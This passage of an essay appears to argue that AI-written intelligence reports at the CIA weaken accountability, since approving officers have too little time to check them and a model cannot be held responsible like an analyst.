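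Ellis's promise that humans will make the "key decisions" doesn't address the problem Meyerriecks raised. A president could think for an hour about an unexplained AI recommendation to move an aircraft carrier, then give the order himself. That would keep Ellis's promise, but the president would still be relying on the kind of advice that Meyerriecks said the CIA couldn't give him.

Martin usefully described intelligence as delegation in the CIA's journal in September 2026. An analyst who has a model do the interpreting delegates it a second time, perhaps without the president's knowledge. The president can question the analyst, and her managers can move her to another job if her judgment is poor. A model has no career to lose, and its next version may not repeat its mistakes, or may make new ones.

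Defenders of AI authorship can reply that satellites have no careers either, and presidents have relied on them for decades. The officer who approves the product is responsible for it, including under Directive 505. This works as long as the officer has a real chance of finding the errors. If she has to approve 50 AI-written reports in an eight-hour day, she has less than ten minutes for each, which is hardly enough to read the report and open two or three of its sources. If the CIA still held her responsible, it would be blaming her for mistakes she had no time to find.
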